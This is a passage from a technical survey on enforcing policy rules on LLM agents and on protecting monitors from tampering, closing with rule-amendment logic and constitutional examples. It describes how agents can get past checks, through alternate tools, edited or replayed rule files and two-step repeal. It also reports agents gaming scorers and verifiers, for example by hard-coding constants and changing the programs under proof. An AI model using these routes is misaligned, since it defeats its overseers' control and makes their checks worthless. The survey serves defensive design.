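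Agent-C also increased the average time Qwen3-32B took to complete an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480, or by 44 per cent. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. These times cover the whole task, including any additional text the model had to generate, so they do not show how much of the delay the solver caused.

### What 100 per cent conformance covers

Agent-C's score of 100 per cent means that the recorded events satisfied the encoded rules. A correct enforcer reaches this score on its own rules with any model, because it never runs a call that breaks them. The score is good evidence that the software does what its proof requires, but much weaker evidence that the agent followed the written policy.

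τ-bench's policies require the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes, but τ-bench has no tool that records it. Kamath and colleagues added one called "action_confirmed", for the model to call after the customer agrees. As with the approvals in Section 3 that came from the agent's own calls, the model could call this tool without asking the customer, and the measured conformance would still be 100 per cent.

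The database checks have a similar limit, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tool's data during the check. If someone transfers an order to another account after Agent-C reads the owner's name but before the tool runs, the agent may act on outdated information. A shop can prevent this by having the tool repeat the check in the same database transaction as the change.

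The zero-harm result is also less certain than it looks. The proof is much stronger evidence than the test for harmful actions that the rules forbid, but the evidence on other kinds of harm is only 17 tasks per domain. If each task had an independent 16 per cent chance of ending in harm, all 17 would still finish without harm about one time in twenty.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, Qwen3-8B reached the same 100 per cent conformance and 42.1 per cent success as with the hand-written rules. The generated rules repeated some checks that the rules for other tools already covered. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one short policy written as clear instructions, and the translation errors in Section 3 are more common in less orderly material.

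### AgentLTL: scoring, blocking and training with the same rules

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same set of rules before and after the run. Its rule language is a version of LTL for finite traces, with variables that range over data in the trace, such as file names. For example, the rule G(search → F cite) requires the agent to cite a source after every search.

AgentLTL scores a finished trace by giving each rule a weight:

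score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

If three rules have weights 3, 2 and 1 and the agent breaks the second, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. This partial credit is useful for comparing models. But an average score can mislead when a rule must never fail, because an agent that pays refunds without verification but follows nine other rules of equal weight still scores 0.9.

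During the run, AgentLTL adds each proposed call to the trace and checks whether a rule is now definitely broken. It checks rules such as G(search → F cite) when the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez compare two ways of responding to a violation. "Block-and-warn" stops the call and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model repeats it with the same arguments. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

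The evaluation covered seven open-weight models on twelve types of procedure, each at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model and setting. The agents had to call simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed order, with loops and branches. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
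| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved five of the seven scores and lowered the two that had been highest without enforcement. It also raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. A warning was usually enough to make models try something else instead of repeating the blocked call.

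Soft-block lowered three scores, including Kimi-K2.6's, which fell from 0.831 to 0.724. When a run ends early, the agent can no longer correct a mistake or finish the remaining steps, so a low score under soft-block does not mean the agent performed more forbidden actions. Elkoussy and Perez say they cannot yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

The scores also depend on the rules, which the researchers generated for each task from a single reference solution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4 per cent of runs without enforcement, but passed only 15.3 per cent of the checks on the overall order of calls. Elkoussy and Perez observed models making calls in parallel that the procedure required in sequence. In a hospital, this could mean giving a drug before the allergy check is back, but with arithmetic tools it may do no harm. Someone writing rules from a policy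 would restrict only the orderings that matter.

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 simple tasks. On two types of procedure left out of training, its share of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent and its compliance score from 0.628 to 0.803. On the full test, it averaged 9 tool calls per task instead of 50. Half of the reward came from the compliance score and half from correct answers and similarity to the reference solution, so the experiment does not show how much the temporal rules contributed.

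Even after training, the model averaged only 0.775 on the full test, so it needs an enforcer as much as the agents in Section 4 that trained with a shield.

Elkoussy and Perez also used AgentLTL to check whether answers came from evidence. They asked three models where to find functions in 16 software projects and gave them tools for reading the files. The rule required every name, path or number in the final answer to appear in some tool output. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of the questions correctly, but none of these answers satisfied the rule, which suggests that the model answered from memory. When a stricter prompt told the models to use only retrieved evidence or refuse, more traces satisfied the rule, but most of the additional compliant traces were refusals. An answer with no names, paths or numbers satisfies the rule automatically, so anyone using such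 a rule has to count refusals separately.

### Predicting a violation and reminding the model

The systems so far act when a proposed step breaks a rule. Alamdari and colleagues add a monitor that tries to intervene earlier. It has the model generate several possible continuations of the run, applies the rules to each of them, and takes the share that contains a violation as the risk. In their experiments the monitor looked three steps ahead. If the risk exceeds a threshold, it intervenes in one of three ways:

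- It generates five candidate steps and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt, written from the formula that remains after progression.
- It takes the next step from a second copy of the model whose prompt contains only the rules and not the task.

The reminder states in plain English what the rule still requires and tells the model to double-check that it complies. In the deadline example from Section 2, a reminder after the first search would tell the model to answer in one of its next two steps. The agents in the experiment were already given all the rules at every step, so the reminder added only which rule was at risk and what it still required.

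Alamdari and colleagues tested the interventions in the three environments from Section 3, with 40 runs for each method. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the rate of violations, and task performance did not drop significantly. But which intervention worked best varied, and a user would have to choose one before seeing the results. The researchers chose models that were capable enough for the tasks but still broke rules fairly often, so the effect may be smaller on stronger models, which break fewer rules.

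A prediction from samples can miss a rare violation. If the true risk over the next three steps is 5 per cent, five sampled continuations will all look safe 77 per cent of the time. With fifty samples this falls to 8 per cent, but the monitor then needs 150 additional model outputs to look three steps ahead. The sampled continuations also contain no new input from the environment after the first step. In the refund example, the monitor would have to predict what the agent does after a customer lookup without knowing whether the lookup found anyone.

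A less demanding method is to estimate the risk from recorded runs. The designer divides sessions into a few states and counts how often each state follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose the recordings show that an unverified session leads to a verification in 70 per cent of cases, to a forbidden refund in 10 per cent, and to a harmless end in 20 per cent. A verified session returns to "unverified" through a logout in 5 per cent of cases and otherwise ends without a violation. If u and v are the risks of an eventual violation from the two states, then:

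u = 0.10 + 0.70v and v = 0.05u

This gives a risk of about 10.4 per cent for an unverified session and 0.5 per cent for a verified one. The monitor would intervene at the start of every session with a threshold of 5 per cent, and never with a threshold of 15 per cent. To give more useful warnings, it would need finer states, such as one for sessions in which the customer has already asked for money. Finer states require more data because each occurs less often in the recordings.

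The assurance from such a model is statistical. If the 10 per cent figure comes from 200 observed cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 6 and 15 per cent. Like the estimated probabilities in Section 4, the figure can become outdated, for example when the shop switches to a new language model. A hard rule against unverified refunds needs no such estimate, because it blocks the payment whatever the risk was, provided the labels are right. A designer can use predictions to remind the agent early and a hard rule to stop the payment if the reminder fails.

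### Comparing the systems

| System | Guarantee | Effect on task success | Delay | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | blocks what its conditions recognise, without a proof | safe robot tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3% | 1 to 3 ms to check conditions, plus any wait for a user or model | not named |
| Agent-C | proof that every executed call can still lead to a compliant run | compliant successes rose by 1.5 to 4.8 points for commercial models and 18 to 35 points for open-weight ones | 44% more time per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and three Qwen3 models, all since superseded |
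| AgentLTL, block-and-warn | none, because a repeated call goes through | correct answers rose by 1.9 points on average | longer runs, because models stop early less often | seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 |
| Prediction and re-prompting by Alamdari and colleagues | none, but a lower rate of violations | no significant loss | several additional model outputs for each prediction | mid- to high-capacity models |

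The success figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because they were measured on different tasks and with different definitions of success. The only direct comparison among these results is by Kamath and colleagues, who tested AgentSpec and Agent-C on the same tasks and had developed one of the two systems themselves.

The tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 show that newer models still break rules about the order of calls. They do not replicate the Agent-C results, because they use different rules and let a repeated violation through. Agent-C's guarantee would still hold for a newer model, since its proof does not depend on the model. Its effect on task success would not necessarily carry over, because that depends on how the model reacts when the enforcer refuses a call. Qwen3.5-397B did better under soft-block than under block-and-warn, while Kimi-K2.6 did much worse. A team that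 switches to a new model can keep its rules and enforcer but has to measure task success again.

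## Keeping the monitor and its rules out of the system's reach

The enforcers in the last two sections work only while they keep running, see every action and hold the right rule. The agent itself can threaten all three conditions. For example, if it can run shell commands on the same machine as its enforcer, it may be able to edit the file that contains the refund rule.

### Three requirements from 1972

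Computer security researchers faced a similar problem when people with different security clearances began to share one computer. In a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called the threat a "malicious user", meaning someone with legitimate access who writes programs to get around the controls. Guarding the outside of the system does not stop such a person. The report therefore recommends a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that makes this comparison has to meet three requirements:

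- Users cannot tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Programs that may skip the check become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small. Anderson's example is GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check for most of the operating system's work on the user's behalf. The operating system was therefore part of the mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check completely. Several attempts to break into it had already succeeded.

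Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for all the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the refund agent, the requirements look like this:

| Requirement | What it means for the refund rule | How a shop could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| every action is checked | each payment goes through the enforcer | the agent also has a web browser and the password for the payment provider's website |
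| nobody can tamper with the check | the agent cannot change the rule, the labelling function, the stored bit or the enforcer's code | the bit is in a database table that the agent's other tools can update |
| the check is small | people can examine everything that the guarantee depends on | a language model decides whether the customer counts as "verified" |

Monitoring the refund formula takes one bit of state and a few lines of code. Most of the trusted computing base is the labelling function, the login system it reads, the operating system and, for Agent-C, the solver.

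### A separate process and read-only files

Many guardrails run inside the agent's own process, so they share its memory and permissions. Dobrin and Chmiel argue in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) that such a guardrail is always within the agent's reach, because code in the same process can replace or skip the checking function.

Running the enforcer as a separate process under its own user account makes it much harder to replace, because the operating system keeps the agent's code from writing to the enforcer's memory and files. This protection holds as long as the agent has no administrator rights and the operating system has no exploitable bug.

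Separation alone does not force the agent to ask for permission. Dobrin and Chmiel cite an example from the launch of a rival product, Galileo Agent Control, in which an agent got past a check on its output by taking the same action through a different tool. The shop should therefore give the payment credentials only to the enforcer and block every other route from the agent to the payment provider. It also has to look for other tools that have the same effect, such as one that issues store credit in place of a refund.

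The rule file should be read-only for both the agent and the enforcer, so that only an administrator's account can change it. The labelling function needs the same protection. So do the start-up settings, because anyone who can edit them could point the enforcer to a different rule file. File permissions do not protect against an intruder who gains administrator rights, and the enforcer cannot distinguish the intruder's edits from legitimate ones.

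### Signed rules and old versions

A digital signature lets the enforcer check who approved a rule. It uses a pair of keys. The private key produces a signature for one particular text, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. If a single character of the text changes, the check fails. For the refund rule, the procedure could be as follows:

1. The rule's owner signs the file on a separate device, so the private key never reaches the shop's servers.
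2. The enforcer checks the signature with the public key every time it loads the file.
3. If the check fails, the enforcer refuses all payments.

An intruder on the server can still delete the file but cannot write a new one that the enforcer will accept. The intruder would have to target the keys instead. Anyone who can replace the public key can sign their own rules and the enforcer will accept them, so the public key needs at least as much protection as the rule did.

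Signatures also don't prevent misuse by the holder of the private key. Dobrin and Chmiel list this among the threats their system does not prevent, although outsiders can detect it afterwards. They plan to require signatures from several people. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved the text, but not that the rule is right or that this person should have been allowed to change it.

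Old rule files are another problem, because their signatures remain valid. Suppose version 7 of the refund rule accepted any earlier verification, and the shop then signed version 8 to add the condition about logging out. An intruder who kept a copy of version 7 can put it back, and it will pass the signature check.

To prevent this, the owner includes a version number in the signed text, and the enforcer stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any file with a lower one. If version 8 is faulty, the owner can return to the old wording only by signing it again as version 9.

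The stored number must be somewhere an intruder cannot reset it. If it is on the same disk as the rule, restoring an old backup brings back both the old rule and the old number. The designer can instead keep the number on a separate server or in a security chip with a counter that only goes up.

A counter also does not let the enforcer detect that a newer version exists. An intruder who intercepts version 9 can keep the enforcer on version 8 indefinitely. An expiry date in the signed file limits how long this can last, but the enforcer will then stop all refunds if nobody renews the file in time.

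Old approvals for single actions cause the same problem. Dobrin and Chmiel give each approval an expiry time and a number that the system accepts only once, so nobody can reuse an old approval for another refund.

### Refusing when the check cannot be completed

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) recommend fail-safe defaults, which base access on permission rather than exclusion. An enforcer that follows this principle fails closed, so no payment goes out if the enforcer crashes, takes too long or returns an answer without a valid signature.

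Dobrin and Chmiel apply the same principle to the system as a whole. The agent does not start without a working enforcer, and it stops taking consequential actions if it loses contact with the enforcer for longer than a set time.

Small details can make the default unsafe. In that system, an empty list of patterns for a path allows everything on that path, so setting such a list is a privileged operation. An empty set of temporal rules also allows everything, because every trace satisfies it. An enforcer that loads an empty rule file after a disk error must treat this as a failure, or it will approve every refund.

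Failing closed makes the system easier to disrupt, because anyone who can overload the enforcer can stop all refunds, including legitimate ones. Dobrin and Chmiel accept such outages and leave the operator to deal with them.

Refusing an action can also do harm, as with the half-finished bank transfer in Section 4, so the enforcer must be able to carry out its stored recovery steps without further approval.

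### Logs that outsiders can check

If an intruder takes over the enforcer, the enforcer may approve everything. A log can reveal this if the intruder cannot rewrite the log unnoticed.

A common way to make log tampering detectable is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. If someone alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6, and repairing that mismatch changes every later hash. An outsider who has kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. They can also detect the deletion of recent entries, which someone with only the shortened log could not.

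Dobrin and Chmiel use a more elaborate version of this method, modelled on a public log that exposes wrongly issued website certificates. An outsider with the rules and the recorded requests can also recalculate each decision. If the log contains an approval where the rules require a refusal, the enforcer is faulty or someone has tampered with it.

Somebody has to carry out this check, and it comes after the money has gone. It also relies on the same labels, so an error such as a false "verified" carries over into it. A payment that bypassed the enforcer leaves no entry in the log, so the shop should also compare the log with the payment provider's records.

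### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at the company ARYA Labs, combined most of these methods in a program they call the Unfireable Safety Kernel. In this name, "kernel" refers to a small program that authorises actions, not to the core of an operating system. They require four properties:

- The control runs in a separate process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
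- It checks every consequential action beforehand and is on the only path to that action.
- It fails closed, both for single requests and for the system as a whole.
- Every allowed action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify, signed with a key that the kernel does not hold.

For the second property, a request passes through four checkpoints on its way to the kernel, and each can refuse it. If a checkpoint is missing, the software build fails.

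Two formal proofs support the third property. The first uses the solver Z3 on a mathematical model of the checkpoints. It shows that if the system is set to fail closed and a checkpoint lets a request through, the kernel has allowed the request and no communication error has occurred. Z3 established that no counterexample exists in the model, but the actual code could differ from the model.

The second proof therefore examines a function in the code the company ships. It uses Kani, a bounded model checker, which tests a program on every possible input up to a fixed size. The function belongs to a safety switch that trips after repeated failures to reach the kernel. Three possible states and two yes-or-no inputs give 12 cases.

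| State of the switch | When a request may go ahead |
|---|---|
| normal | always |
| tripped | only after a waiting period |
| testing the connection | only if no other test request is under way |

An ordinary test can also cover all 12 cases, and Dobrin and Chmiel include one. The function does not decide whether an action complies with the rules. The code for that decision, for signatures and for the log has been tested but has no proof. The system therefore only partly meets the 1972 requirement for complete analysis.

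They first wrote the kernel in Python and later rewrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The two versions gave identical outputs on 1,000 test requests, apart from fields such as timestamps. But after release, a daily comparison on the live system found nine discrepancies that a smaller sample had missed, including differences in decisions.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel by connecting it to a copy of a research system that modifies its own software. They built an adversary that repeatedly tried to change the safety-critical core, with harmless changes to other parts in between.

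| Test | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| attempted changes to the critical core | 704 | all refused |
| harmless changes elsewhere | 296 | all allowed |
| changes of either kind with the kill switch on | 300 | all refused |
| authorisation requests in a separate series of attacks | 6,240 | no successful bypass |

The kernel permitted 296 changes, so it was not refusing everything. The adversary kept attacking the same few components and met the same refusal each time, so the 704 refusals are not independent pieces of evidence. The test recorded the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that permitted changes took effect. It also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or alter the settings of the process that holds the policy.

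Dobrin and Chmiel built both the kernel and the adversary, and they report this test from their own records. Other researchers can repeat many of the simpler tests with the published code, but no outside team has yet tried to break into a running system. Even a failed attempt would prove little. Anderson warned in 1972 that a system's security remains unknown when testers fail to break into it.

### A proof that covers every output of the model

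A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they fall within its assumptions. A cautious verifier, as in Section 1, must assume that the model may make any tool call. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, keep this assumption but verify the software between the model and its tools. They represent the model as a procedure with no body that can return any action the software accepts, so the software must follow the policy for every such action.

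To see how such a proof works for the refund rule, suppose the software stores the bit from Section 2, which should be true exactly when the rule allows a refund.

1. At the start, nobody has verified and the bit is false, so it is correct.
2. If the bit is correct before an action, it is correct afterwards, because a confirmed verification sets it, a logout clears it and nothing else changes it.
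3. The software makes a payment only when the bit is true.

By induction, every payment in every run complies with the rule. The argument doesn't depend on how the model chooses its actions, so it holds for a careless, hostile or future model.

For larger systems, Moon and Varshney write two descriptions, an abstract one that follows the policy and a detailed one of how the software works. They prove that the two start in matching states and that every step of the detailed description corresponds to a step of the abstract one, so the detailed description also follows the policy. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks the proof.

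They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework with four types of action. They proved that the agent can read files only in its workspace, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. These rules are simpler than the refund rule because none depends on the order of earlier events. They leave larger frameworks with dozens of action types to future work.

The guarantee also requires every external effect to pass through the verified interface. It does not cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from such bugs. The guarantee is weaker when the interface permits broad actions. If it permits "run any shell command", the proof guarantees almost nothing about what the agent can do. The proof does not cover whether the agent's statements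 are true.

Mistakes in the policy are harder to notice. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal descriptions and used three automatic checks to reject empty or uninformative ones. In one of four runs, the description never filled in a field that a rule referred to, so the rule was true whatever the program did. The description still passed all three checks and the final proof. The misnamed term "payout" in Section 3 would disable the refund rule in the same way. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every rule applies to something the program can do.

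### Changing the object of the check

Even a correct and protected checker can give a misleading result if the agent can alter what it checks. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a system where a language model writes and improves programs for agents. In one task, the agent must add annotations to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct, without changing the program itself. But the agent can also get a proof by changing the program, for example by giving a variable a different starting value, in which case the verifier has proved a different program correct.

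The table shows results on HumanEvalDafny, a set of such tasks. All these agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the last column gives the share of outputs that broke the rule against changing the program.

| Method | Passed the verifier | Passed with the program unchanged | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model alone | 76.8% | 73.7% | 8.1% |
| an existing hand-built agent | 87.9% | 86.9% | 4.0% |
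| SEVerA without the hard constraint | 88.9% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| SEVerA with the hard constraint | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0% |

SEVerA without the constraint scores slightly higher than the hand-built agent on the verifier alone, but slightly lower when only unchanged programs count. The same reversal occurred on DafnyBench, a larger set, where the three methods without the constraint broke the rule in 7.9 to 10.3 per cent of cases. The first test set contained only about a hundred programs, so small differences between methods there may be due to chance.

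The hard constraint compares the structure of the agent's output with that of the original program and permits only added annotations. If five attempts fail this comparison, SEVerA returns the original program unchanged. The zero in the last column therefore follows from the design and does not show that the model stopped trying to change programs. The comparison works only because SEVerA keeps an original that the agent cannot edit.

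Banerjee and colleagues found a similar pattern with SEVerA's customer-service agents, which ran on the small model Qwen3-8B. Without the policy as a hard constraint, the agents broke it in 10.3 per cent of retail conversations and 25.5 per cent of airline conversations. With the constraint, they never broke it, and their success rate rose from 49.4 to 53.6 per cent in retail and from 44.7 to 52.6 per cent in airline. The airline test had about 40 tasks, so the gain there is about three tasks.

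An agent that can rewrite its own software could also change the checker. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system whose agents work on research problems and can also revise the system's prompts, tools and notes. A protected kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data and the rules for accepting revisions. It rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its files before grading the result. The agents work in sandboxes that do not contain the kernel's code.

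The experiments hardly tested this protection. The agent responsible for proposing revisions proposed none, and the only revision that reached the kernel came from another part of the system. The kernel rejected it because it doubled the cost. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a sandbox but did not search the records systematically for them.

Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times without editing the kernel, usually within one round of work. One task asked for the smallest neural network that can add ten-digit numbers, and the score depended on the number of adjustable values in the network. An agent reduced the count from five to one by writing four of the values into the program as constants. Ganesan acknowledges that two of the scoring programs were exploitable for a full round before the operator fixed them.

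In another run, the task was to build a sorting network with as few comparisons as possible, but an agent wrote a scoring program that gave higher scores to networks with more comparisons. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's validation, an auditing agent and a later independent check all missed the mistake. It did not affect the outcome, because no agent found a smaller valid network.

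The kernel protected this faulty scorer as strictly as it would have protected a correct one. An agent that had noticed the fault during the search could have reported it, as some agents did with other errors in the operator's tools, but could not have fixed it.

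## Rules for amending the rules

Isolation and signatures do not restrict someone who has the authority to change a rule, but an amendment rule can. A change to a rule is an event like any other, so temporal logic can express such restrictions too. If r is the refund rule, a simple amendment rule a is:

G(change(r) → approved(r))

Here change(r) is true when a new version of r takes effect, and approved(r) is true if the right people have approved that exact version by then. The formula is a safety property, because any trace that ends in an unapproved change is a bad prefix. It is also enforceable in the sense of Section 4, because the governor, the program that installs new rules, can block an unapproved version. A rule protected this way is entrenched, meaning it is harder to change than ordinary rules.

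### Repeal in two steps

The formula covers only changes to r, so an administrator who may edit everything else can remove the protection first and then the refund rule.

| Step | Event | Amendment rule in force | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the administrator replaces a with a′, which allows every change | a | none, because a covers only changes to r |
| 2 | the administrator weakens r without approval | a′ | none, because a′ requires no approval |
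| 3 | the agent pays a refund after a logout | a′ | none, because the weakened r allows it |

A monitor that kept the original a and read the whole trace would report a violation at step 2. The governor reports none because it applies the version it holds at each step.

The remedy is to make the amendment rule cover itself:

G ∀x (change(x) → approved(x)), where x can be r or a

Step 1 now needs approval too, so only the approvers can still repeal the refund rule in two steps. They can do so by accident if they treat a new version of *a* as routine maintenance, even though they would refuse to weaken *r*. A request to change *a* should therefore list the changes that the new version would allow.

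### A formal model of the US Constitution

Article V, the US Constitution's amendment rule, may have a gap of this kind. It requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, and it bars amendments that take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. It does not expressly bar amending this restriction itself.

The logician Kurt Gödel claimed at his citizenship hearing that the Constitution allowed a dictatorship. The judge did not want to hear the argument, and it does not appear in Gödel's known letters. In *Modelling the US Constitution to establish constitutional dictatorship*, Zahoransky and Benzmüller (2020) formalised an argument that the legal scholar F. E. Guerra-Pujol later suggested. In their model, a dictatorship exists if one person or institution holds legislative, executive and judicial power. They assume that an amendment creating one would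 also take away the states' votes in the Senate, so Article V blocks it at first.

| Time | Constitution in force | Proposal | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | the present one | amendment 1 lifts the restriction on Senate votes | no |
| t2 | the present one with amendment 1 | amendment 2 gives all three powers to the President | no |
| t3 | the present one with both amendments | none | yes |

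The model uses higher-order logic, in which a formula can be about all formulas of a certain type. This suits Article V, a rule about amendments, because the model represents amendments as formulas. The only temporal operator is X, "at the next time point". Zahoransky and Benzmüller let each time point lead only to the one directly after it. Otherwise X would mean "at every later time point", and a ratified amendment would have to stay in force forever. Real amendments can be repealed, as the one on Prohibition was. The model also has a dummy time point after t3, because its axioms about the next time point would otherwise cause a contradiction at t3.

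The argument then runs as follows:

1. If an amendment is on the table and has enough support, the states ratify it by the next time point.
2. Whatever a ratified amendment states becomes true.
3. At t1, Congress may propose only amendments that preserve the states' votes in the Senate. Amendment 1 meets this condition, because it changes only Article V.
4. At t2 the condition no longer applies, so Congress may propose amendment 2, which takes effect at t3.

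Zahoransky and Benzmüller used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that there is no dictatorship at t1 or t2 and that there is one at t3. A search tool also found an example that satisfies all the axioms, so the result does not come from a contradiction among them.

The proof covers less of the argument than the table suggests, because its result doesn't depend on amendment 1. Zahoransky and Benzmüller tried two ways to write this amendment. The first negated the restriction, which would require somebody to propose an amendment that takes away a state's vote. The second stated that a proposal may or may not preserve the states' votes, which is true of every proposal and so changes nothing. They included both, but lifted the restriction by leaving it out of the axioms for t2. The model also assumes that both amendments have enough support. It therefore shows that the two-step route is consistent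 with the modelled rules, but not whether Congress and the states would ever take it.

The route also depends on reading Article V literally. In *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, Suber agrees that the words protect only the equal vote. But he notes that most commentators infer that the clause is protected too, since it would otherwise be pointless. He finds it most sensible to infer the same protection for both. Every state could lose its equal vote once the clause is gone, so every state would have to consent to the repeal.

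Lawyers in other countries have debated the same manoeuvre. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses "double amendment", a theory the jurist Ferreira Filho defended in 1995 as a way around clauses that forbid certain amendments. A court can close such a gap by inferring what the drafters must have meant, but a runtime governor cannot, so whoever writes a formula has to include the self-protection in it.

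### Rules that protect themselves

A self-entrenched rule restricts its own amendment. The restriction can be incomplete, as when both the refund rule and the amendment rule require three approvals. It can also be complete, as in Suber's example, "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended."

Self-protection raises the question of whether an amendment rule can apply to itself. Suppose the shop's amendment rule makes a change valid if and only if three of five keyholders approve it, and three keyholders approve a new version that requires four. The new version gets its authority from the old one, but under the new version three approvals are not enough. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that this reasoning is contradictory because its conclusion is inconsistent with the premise that supports it. He concluded that no amendment rule can authorise its own amendment.

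*The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (Suber, 1990) describes a dilemma about the highest amendment rule in a legal system. If the rule can change itself, the law contains a contradiction. If it cannot, nobody can ever lawfully change it, because no higher rule exists.

One reply is that the two versions apply at different times, the old one until the change and the new one afterwards. Suber concludes that this does not remove the contradiction from Ross's account of law. It seems sufficient for software, however, because a governor does not have to derive the new rule logically from the old one. It runs the old check once and then stores the new rule, and a temporal formula can describe both states without contradiction.

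Ross's solution was an unwritten rule above the amendment clause. It requires people to obey the authority that the clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. Suber calls this rule invisible and immutable in the chapter *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*. Ross avoids the contradiction by accepting the other half of the dilemma, a rule that nobody can change.

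Suber agrees with Ross that self-amendment involves a contradiction but denies that this makes it unlawful. He points out that 47 US states have amended their own amendment clauses without anyone challenging the change as contradictory. Illinois, for example, allowed only one constitutional amendment to be considered at a time, and in 1950 it used that procedure to raise the limit to three. In Suber's view, a legal change is valid if officials and citizens accept it as law, whether or not it follows logically from earlier rules.

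The two accounts disagree about whether a rule that completely protects itself can be repealed. If validity depends on logical inference, nobody can repeal it. Suber compares the situation to a prison with two doors, where the prisoner has to open the outer door first but can reach only the inner one. If validity depends on acceptance, the public can repeal the rule and a court can uphold the repeal.

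The accounts also differ on whether a single amendment can remove both a protected rule and its protection. The legal scholar Douglas Linder, whom Suber quotes, wrote that "only a hide-bound formalist" would see a significant difference between one amendment and two. For a governor, the difference can determine whether the changes are accepted. If the amendment rule a covers only r, the governor rejects a package that replaces a and r together, because the package includes an unapproved change to r, but it accepts the same changes made separately, with a replaced first.

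A governor works by inference alone, so if its formula is G(¬change(r) ∧ ¬change(a)), it will refuse every change to the two rules for as long as it runs, even if everyone at the shop wants one. But the people who control the server can shut the governor down and install another, so a rule that is unchangeable in software is protected only as long as they are willing to keep running that software.

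### Repeal that leaves the text intact

A change can also disable a rule without altering its text or the amendment rule. Suber's book has chapters on amendment by interpretation, by implication and by desuetude (long disuse). Similar changes could disable the refund rule.

| What changes | Possible effect on the refund rule |
|---|---|
| the meaning of a term | a lookup that finds no customer counts as "verified" |
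| the exceptions | a new rule with higher priority exempts refunds below €200 |
| the approvers | new keyholders approve a change that the old ones would have refused |
| the enforcement | the enforcer records violations but no longer blocks payments |

New Mexico provides a real example of the first kind. One section of its amendment clause lets the legislature propose amendments at "any regular session", and another allows only a constitutional convention to change that section. Regular sessions were once held only in odd-numbered years. In 1964 the state introduced annual sessions through an ordinary amendment to a different article. The amendment limited the new even-year sessions to a short list of topics, which did not include constitutional amendments.

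Suber recounts that the state's Attorney General concluded in 1965 that the 1964 change had altered the protected section, although no convention had met. His successor thought that "regular session" had kept its old meaning and nothing had changed. Both agreed that the legislature could propose amendments only in odd-numbered years, but it proposed eight in 1970. The second Attorney General doubted that a court would strike them down if voters ratified them. The 1964 change made the constitution harder to amend, but the same method could make a protected rule easier to break.

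The amendment rule can cover such changes if x ranges over everything that gives the refund rule its effect, including the labelling function, the order of priority among rules, the enforcer's settings and the list of approvers. But routine work, such as adapting the labelling function to a new login system, then needs the same approval as a change to the refund rule.

### The Cape franchise

South Africa's Parliament removed a protected right by changing the composition of the body that had to approve the change. The South Africa Act of 1909 protected the right of non-white men in the Cape Province to vote on the same roll as white men. Parliament could remove this right only if two-thirds of all members of both houses agreed in a joint sitting. The amendment clause, section 152, applied the same requirement to itself, so Parliament could not first repeal the requirement by an ordinary majority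 and then remove the right.

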